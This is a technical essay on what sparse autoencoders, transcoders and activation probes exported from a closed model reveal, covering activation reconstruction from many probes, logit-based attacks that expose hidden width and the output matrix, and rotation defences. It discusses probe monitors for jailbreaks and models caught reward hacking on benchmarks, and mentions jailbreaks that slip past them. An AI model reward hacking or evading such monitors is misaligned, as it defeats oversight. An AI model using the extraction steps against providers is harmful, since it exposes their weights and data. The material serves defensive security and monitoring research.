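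A strict minimum would rule out some good probes, such as the sleeper-agent probe described in the first section, which came from a few contrasting prompts. Anthropic found that the same generic prompts worked across several base models and several triggers, so the exact wording may not matter much, and she could meet the minimum by writing 100 paraphrases of each prompt. The provider could also waive the rule for texts that she wrote herself and that contain nothing private, since she would learn only how the model represents a harmless question.

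### What thousands of probes add up to

Large classes do not protect the activations if the researcher chooses the labels and can ask for many probes on the same texts. Take four texts with activations x₁ to x₄, and split them into pairs in all three possible ways:

| Probe | "Yes" texts | "No" texts |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| w₂ | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| w₃ | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

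With m as the mean of all four, x₁ = m + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/2. If one entry has the values 5, 1, 2 and 0 on the four texts, the mean is 2 and the three differences are 2, 3 and 1, so the formula gives 2 + (2 + 3 + 1)/2 = 5. The same formula with some of the signs reversed gives the other three activations.

The same method works with 2,048 texts. A standard set of 2,047 labellings each puts 1,024 texts in each class, which satisfies any reasonable minimum class size. The 2,047 mean differences and the overall mean take 29 MB, and the researcher can calculate the activation of every text from them. A reviewer who reads the labels would notice that they look like random noise. A researcher could hide the pattern among plausible categories, but would need more probes.

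A researcher who receives 3,000 trained probes gets at most 3,000 activations' worth of data, or 43 MB, because each probe has as many numbers as one activation. That is far less than the 50 million activations used to train even a small dictionary, but it is enough to expose the activations of a few thousand sensitive texts or to map much of the space the layer uses.

The provider's best protection is to keep the number of probes far below the number of texts. A hundred probes on 10,000 texts give 100 equations for 10,000 unknown activations, too few to solve for them unless the classes differ by only a handful of texts. At that ratio, 3,000 probes need 300,000 texts. If each text has 500 tokens, processing them all takes one node three hours and costs about $70, not including the work of labeling them.

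A set of 3,000 named directions is in effect a small dictionary designed by the researcher, even when no individual activation can be recovered from it. Anyone who had the weights could use some of those directions to alter the model's behaviour. The export budget should therefore count directions as well as bytes.

### When a probe beats a dictionary

Three studies from 2025 tested whether a dictionary helps when the researcher already knows which concept to detect. The usual method is to fit the probe to the SAE's latents instead of the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this on 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They also tested harder conditions, where a handful of meaningful latents might be expected to help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but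 adding them to a set of ordinary methods and picking the best by validation score gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results from a test closer to the cyberattack example. The task was to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent did much worse, and a probe on about 20 latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAE probes probably did worse because a dictionary discards part of every activation, including some of the information needed to detect harmful intent. After these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower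 priority.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared detection methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The difference of means reached an average AUROC of about 0.94, against about 0.70 for an SAE latent chosen by its written description. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the SAE's score to about 0.92, so much of the gap came from descriptions that matched their latents badly. But a researcher whose labels are good enough to find the right latent could use them to fit a probe directly, and the provider would not need to train a dictionary.

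None of these studies used a model near the size of the example model, and a wider or better dictionary might narrow the gap. A probe is still the sensible first request for a known property, since it costs a few dollars, compared with nearly two thousand for a dictionary.

Dictionaries still have the advantage that they can find something nobody thought to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that the negative results concern known concepts and don't count against this use. The clearest case is a search for a backdoor, because the researcher has no examples of the trigger. However, the instability between seeds described in the previous section limits what she can conclude if she finds nothing.

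Dictionaries can also show what a probe relies on. *Making linear probes interpretable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends training a sparse probe on latents, so that most weights go to zero and the researcher can see which latents matter. If a cyberattack probe put most of its weight on a latent for rude language, she would know that her labelled texts were flawed. Google DeepMind's team also found SAEs helpful for spotting faults in datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results from simpler methods.

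An SAE probe needs only part of the dictionary. When Goodfire trained probes on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to detect personal data, it ignored the decoder because the probes use only the latent values. For the example model, a probe on 20 latents would need their encoder vectors, thresholds and weights, about 290 KB in total. The provider could train the dictionary, use it to build the probe, and export only the probe.

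### Probes in use

Companies use probes mainly because they take little computing to run. The model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic per token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on synthetic text matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to serious harm, with about a millionth of the computing. The workshop version reported a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real data unlike the training text.

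Whether a probe is accurate enough depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose a million conversations include 100 attack requests, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,100 conversations, of which only 90 are attacks. Blocking them all would annoy many innocent users. The common solution is a cascade, in which the probe screens every conversation and passes only the flagged ones, here about 1% of the traffic, to a language model for review.

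Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They compared methods by a weighted error rate that counted false alarms on harmless text most heavily. Using a probe and passing 8% of inputs on to Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

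Long inputs were the main difficulty. A plain linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack barely changes the score of a long document. If 20 consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token document score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99. Kramár and colleagues did better by averaging over windows of 10 tokens and taking the highest average, which in this example is +5. They trained only on shorter inputs, because long ones would have raised the training cost more than tenfold. Their probes also put each activation through a small neural network first, and they trained many with different seeds to find a good one. The provider has to train a probe like that on the activations, because a researcher can't build it from means and a covariance matrix. The file also grows from 14 KB to a megabyte or more.

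Anthropic also described a cascade in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that combines linear probes with separate classifier models. It cost a fortieth as much to run as a single large classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight of their forbidden questions. The two companies' results are hard to compare directly. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic's probes read all layers and the model's answers, and look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's read one middle layer and only the user's input, in a field where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. Existing jailbreaks got past every method Google tested more than 1% of the time, and the probes did little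 against attackers who adapted to them.

Probes can also help detect behavior that a model hides. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, including Kimi K3, engaged in reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score on a task, in 50% to 96% of attempts on common benchmarks. Goodfire took the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies cheating. Probes for that direction caught cases that a language model missed when it read the models' written reasoning. Goodfire is describing a product it sells, but an outsider could use the method on a closed model, since it needs only synthetic texts and returns one vector.

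Goodfire also checked what the direction meant by searching for the internet texts that activated it most, and found passages about gaming speed tests and about an AI that cheated by hiding information. The researcher can ask the provider to run the same search on public text and send her the top passages, so she can check whether the vector tracks cheating or merely code.

For many jobs, an outside researcher needs no probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends using a language model for most classification, and she can send the closed model's answers to any classifier without asking the provider for anything. A probe is worth negotiating for when she has to check a huge volume of text, or when she suspects that the model's words don't reflect what it is doing.

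## What a sparse autoencoder reveals about the model's weights

A linear probe for the example model has 7,168 numbers, while an SAE with 65,536 latents has 940 million. The model's weights influence all 940 million, because the SAE learns from activations that the weights produce. Before releasing the SAE file, the provider has to judge whether a competitor or a thief could use it to infer the weights.

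| Fact about the model | In the SAE file? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | Yes | Anyone can count the numbers in one decoder vector |
| Typical size of the activations | Usually | The scaling constants give it, unless the normalisation rule scales every vector to length 1 |
| Layer | Only if someone writes it there | The vectors carry no label, and a fraction such as "five sixths" hides the number of layers |
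| Average activation | By inference | The SAE's offset usually ends up close to it |
| Descent from a known open model | By inference | A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its base model's directions |
| A few individual weight vectors | Perhaps | Some decoder vectors may match them |
| Number of layers, attention heads and MLP neurons | No | None of them affects the shape of the file |
| Weights of the layers after the SAE's layer | No | They play no part in computing the activations |
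| Most of the remaining weights | No | The file is too small |

The last row follows from the file sizes, which at 8 bits per number are 0.94 GB for the dictionary and 1 TB for the weights. If the weights don't compress, even a dictionary file deliberately filled with stolen weights would hold less than 0.1% of them. Very wide dictionaries lose this protection because they approach the size of the weights.

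File size is a poor measure of how much an honestly trained dictionary reveals about the model. Ten SAEs trained with different seeds at one layer take ten times the space of one, but they all describe the same activations, so the tenth reveals much less than the first. Conversely, the hidden width fits in 13 bits, but providers still treat it as a secret.

### Why the hidden width is a secret

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. A model's hidden width is a clue to its size and architecture. It tends to rise with the number of parameters, so a competitor can use it to compare the sizes of a company's models.

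Until 2024, anyone could measure the width of some closed models through the public interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how. The last step of a language model multiplies a hidden vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score. Suppose a toy model has a hidden width of 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and an output matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1):

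| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 3, −3) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 0) |

The third list of scores is half of the first plus a sixth of the second. Every later list will also be a mix of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the scores can tell that the hidden width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects slightly more lists than the width and counts how many are independent. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count was 2,047. On GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, it was 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

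OpenAI's interface didn't return whole lists of scores. It returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with the likeliest token, until they had the whole list. They did this with OpenAI's permission on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Output matrix |
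|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted; estimated cost $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not extracted; estimated cost $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not extracted; estimated cost $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the team did not extract three of the output matrices, and it deleted the data from the attack. It recovered the others almost exactly, up to an unknown d × d matrix, because mixing the entries of the hidden vector and reversing the mixing in the output matrix leaves the scores unchanged.

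Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found much the same attack and, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their count came out between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers like powers of two and faulty outputs would push the count up. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. They warned that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP layers and runs each token through only a few of them.

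A common rule of thumb for models without mixture-of-experts layers estimates the parameter count as 12 × width² × layers. For the example model, with a width of 7,168 and 60 layers, such a guess gives 37 billion parameters, which is 1/27 of the true number.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the team suggested was to refuse queries that combine the bonus with log-probabilities, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Another is to add noise to the scores, but this may do little to hide the model's width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a toy model's width of 64 could be recovered at every noise level tested, while the error in the recovered output matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

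Providers have not closed this channel completely. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the user had not asked about. Although this leak concerns inputs rather than weights, it suggests that real interfaces still expose more than their designers intended.

An SAE reveals the model's exact width without any of this effort. Finlayson and colleagues point out that this is a small loss on its own, because the width doesn't let a competitor recover the output matrix or improve its own model. But the width is part of the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's researchers.

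### Why the training objective hides most of the weights

The model's weights affect an SAE's loss only through the activations x. If two sets of weights give the same activations at the SAE's layer for every text, every possible dictionary has the same loss on both. With the same seed and data order, training would produce the same dictionary, apart from rounding.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines a reproducible SAE using a distribution of activations, not the language model's weights. An SAE is reproducible under this definition if two independent training runs on that distribution end with nearly the same latents, apart from their order and sign.

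Many different weights give the same activations. In the toy transformer from the first section, the residual stream for "bank" is a sum:

(0.4, 0.7, 2) + (3, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 0) = (3.4, 3.7, 2)

Attention added the second vector and the MLP layer added the third. If attention had added (0, 3, 0) and the MLP layer (3, 0, 0), the SAE would have received the same activation, so the SAE alone can't separate their contributions. To do that, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) subtracts the MLP layer's output from the residual stream, encodes the vector with and without that output, and compares the latents. This requires the MLP output, which isn't in the file.

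Even if the outsider knew what each part contributed, different weights inside a part could produce the same contribution. Suppose the toy MLP layer has one neuron that reads the first entry, subtracts 0.4 and writes the result along (0, 1, 0). For "bank" it computes 3.4 − 0.4 = 3 and writes (0, 3, 0). Two neurons that each double the first entry, subtract 0.8 and write along (0, 0.25, 0) would have the same effect. Each computes 6 and writes (0, 1.5, 0), for a total of (0, 3, 0).

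Khilar measured this freedom for a toy model's outputs. The model had an MLP layer with 32 neurons and 2,048 input weights, and its inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The outputs did not constrain 1,792 of the input weights (87.5%), because those weights act only on directions that the inputs never use. Adding two neurons that cancel each other also left every output unchanged, so the outputs did not determine the number of neurons either. Khilar concludes that this is why nobody has extended Carlini and colleagues' attack below the last layer. The result comes from a model small enough to check by hand, but SAEs face the same obstacle, since they too are trained only on what the weights produce.

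The layers after the SAE's position are easier to rule out because they play no part in computing the activations. If the SAE is five sixths of the way through a 60-layer model, this excludes the last ten layers. If the trillion parameters are spread evenly across the layers, about 167 billion of them do not affect the SAE file.

A thief doesn't need the original weights, since any set that behaves the same way would do, and this weakens the argument from equivalent weights. But a working copy has to compute activations from text, and the SAE starts from activations that the model has already computed. Its decoder lists the directions that make up an activation and its encoder detects them, but neither specifies which text produces which activation.

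### Where weights could show through

The argument so far shows that the file cannot determine the weights, but the file could still contain some of them. A decoder vector and a weight vector that writes to the residual stream are both lists of 7,168 numbers in the same coordinates, so anyone with the file has vectors that can be compared entry by entry with large parts of the model.

Some decoder vectors may even be copies of a neuron's output direction. In the toy SAE from the first section, latent 4 has the decoder vector (0, 1, 0), the same direction in which the toy MLP neuron writes. Training could produce such a match in a real model, because a neuron that fires rarely and writes strongly adds a sparse component to the activations, and SAE training rewards finding those components.

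Most real latents probably don't match a single neuron's weights this closely. The residual stream five sixths of the way through the model sums the output of 50 layers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks a neuron into its meanings by taking the 15 public SAE decoder vectors that have the highest dot product with the neuron's weights. If a neuron is typically a mixture of 15 latents, few latents will equal a neuron. In the worst case, each of the 65,536 decoder vectors would match a different weight vector, and together they would reveal 470 million weights, or 0.05% of the model.

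#### Latents that line up with the output matrix

The best evidence that SAEs inherit structure from the weights is in Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). They compared public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with the models' weights, without running any text through the models. To see which next tokens a latent promotes, they multiplied its decoder vector by the output matrix. They counted a latent as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens.

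Averaged across layers, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on Liu and Deng's choice of thresholds, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds. They also removed 100 semantic latents per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the score of the token that each should promote most. In 88% to 100% of cases, the change was larger than for a comparable latent. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparable ones.

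Other latents aligned with the weights that determine which tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one of these latents changed the attention it was expected to affect by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable latent. So decoder vectors, particularly in late layers, contain information about the matrices that are applied to them.

An outsider can't repeat this analysis on a closed model, because every step multiplies a latent by weights that the provider keeps. The danger is that the provider publishes the product. Let W be the output matrix and T the table of how much each latent raises the score of each token. Then

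T = WD

and anyone who has T and the decoder D can solve for W, as long as the table covers at least 7,168 independent latents. For a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, that would give away 1.1 billion weights exactly. The short lists of promoted tokens that researchers usually attach to latents are far safer. Ten scores for each of 65,536 latents come to 655,360 equations, far too few to determine 1.1 billion unknowns.

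#### What SAEs of untrained models add

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that a dictionary full of sensible-looking features holds much of what the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension of the model and kept 32 active, and they trained each SAE on 100 million tokens. They then had a language model write explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, and tested how well the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

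On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the accuracy curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version had an advantage. In a control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that words had no consistent representation, and the explanations did little better than chance. Latents in the random models tended to fire on one token or a handful at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

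Much of what makes a dictionary readable therefore comes from the text and the general design of a transformer, so a competitor who finds thousands of plausible features in it may have learned little about the weights. But the result doesn't prove that SAEs hide the weights, since random weights also shape the activations and the SAE has to adapt to their directions too.

Heap and colleagues also use a piece of algebra that should worry a provider. If an activation x is a sparse sum Dz, then multiplying it by a matrix M gives

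Mx = (MD)z

so the same latent values rebuild the result from the dictionary MD. Someone with well-matched dictionaries for both sides of a purely linear step could divide one by the other and recover M. Two points in the residual stream have nonlinear steps between them, so a pair of ordinary SAEs doesn't allow this. Attention, however, ends with a matrix multiplication before it adds its result to the stream, and a provider that released dictionaries for both sides of that multiplication should assume that it had released the matrix.

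### Training in rotated coordinates

The provider can remove the shared coordinates at almost no cost. It picks a random rotation, which is an orthogonal matrix Q (one with QᵀQ = I), and keeps it secret. It then gives the SAE Qx in place of x. For any SAE with encoder E, decoder D and offset b, the rotated one has EQᵀ, QD and Qb, and it behaves identically:

TopK(EQᵀ(Qx − Qb)) = TopK(E(x − b)) = z

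‖Qx − (QDz + Qb)‖² = ‖Q(x − Dz − b)‖² = ‖x − x̂‖²

The latents and the loss stay the same, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. The argument also works for the ReLU version, because the L1 penalty depends only on z. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting the loss of an L1 dictionary so that the activations enter it only through their inner products with one another, which a rotation doesn't change.

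Suppose Q rotates the first two entries by 90 degrees, so that (a, b, c) becomes (−b, a, c). The activation (3.4, 3.7, 2) becomes (−3.7, 3.4, 2), and latent 1's encoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The score is 2.96 + 2.04 = 5.0, as before.

For the example model, Q takes 103 MB at 16 bits and stays inside the boundary. Rotating each activation takes about 11% as much arithmetic as running the encoder with 65,536 latents. The provider can avoid that arithmetic by training normally and rotating the finished matrices once. This is probably better because Adam, a common optimiser, adjusts each parameter at its own rate, so training in rotated coordinates would give a slightly different dictionary. Rotating before the 8-bit rounding may also improve accuracy, since it spreads an unusually large entry over all 7,168 coordinates.

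The researcher loses little, because she can only apply the dictionary to activations inside the boundary, where the provider's software can apply Q first. Someone who has stolen the weights, or bought them from an employee, can no longer expect a decoder vector to work when added to the model's activations. An outsider also can't check whether decoder vectors match weight vectors, and the calculation with T now gives WQᵀ instead of W. This is the output matrix up to a rotation, and Khilar shows that nobody can recover it more exactly from a model's scores alone.

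#### What the rotation leaves visible

A rotation Q preserves the angles between latents, because (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion such pairs. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026), how strongly two latents interact depends on the inner product of their decoder vectors, how often they are active together, and how strongly they are active together. A rotation changes none of these. If the provider built the closed model on an open-weight one, the angles could also identify it, because an outsider could train an SAE on the open model and look for latents with the same pattern of angles.

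That comparison could also break the rotation. Suppose the outsider knows some directions in both coordinate systems. Let the columns of V be the original vectors and the columns of V′ the rotated ones. With 7,168 independent pairs,

Q = V′V⁻¹

and with fewer pairs, she learns how Q acts on the part of the space that they span. A hundred pairs cover 1.4% of the dimensions.

An open base model could supply enough pairs. Paulo and Belrose measured a 30% overlap between seeds, and at that rate 65,536 latents would give nearly 20,000 pairs, more than twice the number needed. Fine-tuning would reduce the overlap, and the matched vectors would only roughly agree, but the errors would partly average out over that many pairs. She would still need to find the matches, for instance from the angles or by comparing which latents fire on the same test texts.

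The provider can also reveal pairs by accident. If it released 3,000 probes in the original coordinates last year and releases rotated versions of them this year, it has revealed how Q acts on up to 42% of the dimensions. It should use one Q for everything it exports from a layer, starting with the first file. A thief who has the model's weights can undo the rotation without any pairs, by running text through the model and searching for the Q that makes the dictionary reconstruct the activations.

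Using a different rotation for each layer gives limited protection. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activations in neighbouring layers point in similar directions, more so in larger models. An outsider with dictionaries from two neighbouring layers could probably match many of their latents and put both dictionaries in the same coordinates, but still wouldn't know the original coordinates.

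A plain rotation also leaves the model's width visible, but the provider can disguise it. Carlini and colleagues describe a trick for the output layer that makes GPT-2 small look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768 by adding dimensions that carry only noise. For the dictionary, the provider could add 1,024 small random entries to each vector before rotating, which would make the model appear 8,192 wide and the file 14% larger. The noise would have to be about as strong as the weakest real dimensions. Otherwise, the outsider could find the true width by counting independent directions, as in the attack on the output layer.

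### A recovery test on open models

No published experiment appears to have tried to recover a model's weights from a released dictionary. The closest work extracts weights from much smaller networks, with more access to them. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its results "assisted extraction" because several stages of its attack read the network's gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of its earlier layers. A dictionary doesn't remove any of the obstacles that, according to Carlini and colleagues, keep the earlier methods from scaling to production language models. These include attention, residual connections, size, and token inputs, which an attacker cannot vary by tiny amounts.

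The lack of an experiment is weak evidence that dictionaries are safe, because few people have had a reason to try. Anyone with a single GPU could settle much of the question. Gemma Scope provides SAEs for Gemma 2, whose weights are public, so researchers can check every guess against the truth. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a hidden width of 2,304 and 9,216 neurons per MLP layer, the test could go like this:

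1. Take the 16,384-latent SAE for the residual stream halfway through the model.
2. For each neuron in every layer, find the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity (ignoring the sign) to the neuron's output vector. Do the same for the token embeddings and the rows of the output matrix.
3. Compare the neurons in the first 13 layers with those in the last 13. The later neurons cannot have shaped these activations directly, so they show how much similarity arises just because all layers share the same coordinates.
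4. Repeat the test with an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did, and with SAEs of other widths.
5. Repeat it with SAEs trained on the MLP layers' own outputs, where individual neurons should be easiest to find.

Step 2 needs about 4 billion comparisons for the neurons, which takes seconds. In 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Real vectors will match more closely than that even without a leak, because the model doesn't use all directions equally. The later layers and the random model are therefore more informative baselines. If the share of early neurons with a match above 0.9 is no higher than the share of late ones, the residual-stream SAE probably contains almost no copies of weights.

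Even if some decoder vectors are copies of weights, they may be no use to a thief, who has the dictionary but not the true weights and so can't tell which vectors are copies. *Extraction meets Distillation* points out that accurate weight directions don't necessarily produce a useful classifier. A second stage of the test would measure how much the copies help. The team would start two fresh models with Gemma's architecture, one with random weights and one with decoder vectors in place of some of the neurons' output vectors, and train both to imitate Gemma's answers. If the second model needs noticeably less text to reach the same accuracy, the dictionary would save a thief a significant amount of work. Repeating this stage with a rotated dictionary would show how much protection the rotation gives. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would be the hardest to test, because the public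 dictionaries cover much smaller models.

The provider can make the comparison in step 2 before release, without waiting for these results, because it holds both the weights and the dictionary. Multiplying every weight of the example model by 65,536 decoder vectors takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. At 10 trillion a second, which is slow for a current GPU, that takes under two hours. The provider could then drop any latent that matches a weight vector too closely, or keep every latent and rotate the whole dictionary.

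## How much of the model a transcoder copies

An SAE only reconstructs the activation it receives, so its holder can't use it to do any of the model's work. A transcoder approximates the MLP layer's computation. In the toy case from the first section, the layer turned (3.4, 0.7, 2) into (0, 3, 0), and the transcoder turned it into (0, 2.8, 0). Anyone with the transcoder file can run this approximation on any vector without the provider.

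Exporting a transcoder exports an approximate working copy of one component of the model. Many different weights can produce the same activations, which makes it hard to recover the weights from an SAE. This doesn't protect the component here, because whoever holds the transcoder can use it in place of the layer's original neurons.

### The size of the copy

At the example model's width, a transcoder with 131,072 latents has 1.88 billion parameters. Kimi K2's public configuration file gives two kinds of MLP layer to compare it with. The first layer is dense, which means that every token passes through all of its 18,432 neurons. Three weight matrices connect those neurons to the residual stream, two for reading and one for writing:

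3 × 7,168 × 18,432 = 396 million weights

The other 60 are mixture-of-experts layers. Each has 384 small MLPs, called experts, with 2,048 neurons apiece, plus one expert that every token uses. A router picks 8 of the 384 for each token. The total is

385 × 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 17 billion weights

| Component | Parameters | Size at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Dense MLP layer | 0.40 billion | 0.4 GB |
| Transcoder, 131,072 latents | 1.88 billion | 1.9 GB |
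| Mixture-of-experts layer | 17 billion | 17 GB |
| 60 transcoders | 113 billion | 113 GB |
| 60 mixture-of-experts layers | 1,017 billion | 1,017 GB |

The transcoder is almost five times as large as the dense layer, so its size doesn't limit how much of that layer it could copy. But it is only a ninth as large as the mixture-of-experts layer. Unless most of that layer is redundant, the transcoder has to leave out some of what the layer computes, probably the parts needed for only a few texts.

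Sparsity limits the copy more tightly. Both kinds of layer use 18,432 neurons for any one token (nine experts of 2,048 neurons add up to the same number), but the transcoder builds its output from only 32 decoder vectors. Paulo and colleagues explain that a transcoder with a given set of active latents is a low-rank linear map, so it can write in only a few directions, while an MLP layer with a given set of active neurons has a relatively high rank. They therefore added a direct linear path from input to output, called a skip connection.

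### Replacing one layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) ran the first thorough test of transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder and measured the prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. For comparison, they ran each model with that layer's output fixed at its average. Transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs of the same sparsity, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. However, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

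The comparison with a fixed output matters because a model can often lose one MLP layer without much harm. Suppose replacing the layer with a transcoder raises the loss by 0.5%. The transcoder has kept 90% of the layer's contribution to the predictions if holding the layer's output fixed raises the loss by 5%, but only half if holding it fixed raises the loss by 1%.

Paulo and colleagues made the comparison described in the first section on three models larger than Pythia-160M as well. Each dictionary in the table below kept 32 latents active.

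| Model | Latents | Rise in loss with an SAE | Rise in loss with a skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder fell further behind the SAE when 64 latents were active instead of 32, raising the loss by 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE and 0.59% for a skip transcoder. All of these models have dense MLP layers. A mixture-of-experts layer is probably harder to copy, because the router sends different tokens through different weights.

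A small part of a transcoder can reproduce most of a skill. Dunefsky and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier researchers had traced this ability largely to one MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with a transcoder and switched off all but a few latents. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and matching this took many more of the original neurons. The whole transcoder did not quite match the original layer, partly because one latent raised the probability of every year equally. A provider that deletes most of a transcoder's latents before release can't assume it has deleted most of the layer's abilities.

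### Replacing every layer

When only one layer is replaced by a copy, it receives correct inputs from the layers before it, but when every layer is a copy, errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. In the toy case, the copied layer leaves the residual stream at (3.4, 3.5, 2) instead of (3.4, 3.7, 2). Suppose the next MLP layer has a neuron that reads the second entry, subtracts 3.6 and writes ten times the result along the third entry. With the true stream, it computes 0.1 and writes (0, 0, 1). With the copied stream, it computes −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero, so it writes nothing. The 5% error in the second entry removes the neuron's entire output, even if the next layer is copied perfectly.

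A rough model shows how the errors build up. Let r(l) be the share of the stream that is wrong after l layers. Suppose each copy gets 20% of its output wrong even when its input is right, and also passes on a fraction g of any error in its input. If all layers write about equally much, in unrelated directions, then

r(l) = [(l − 1) × r(l − 1) + 0.2 + g × r(l − 1)] / l

With g = 0, the error stays at 20% at any depth, because the correct part of the stream grows as fast as the wrong part. With g = 0.5, it reaches 37% after 60 layers, and with g = 0.8 it reaches 62%. The model's depth therefore matters much less than how strongly each layer reacts to a wrong input.

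The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents each write to several layers. The largest had 10 million latents and replaced all 17 MLP layers of a small research model, while the attention layers stayed the same. The rebuilt model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse.

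The team counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Including the easy tokens would have raised the figure, and including those the original got wrong would probably have lowered it. The transcoder left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, left 21.7% unexplained despite having three times as many latents (30 million).

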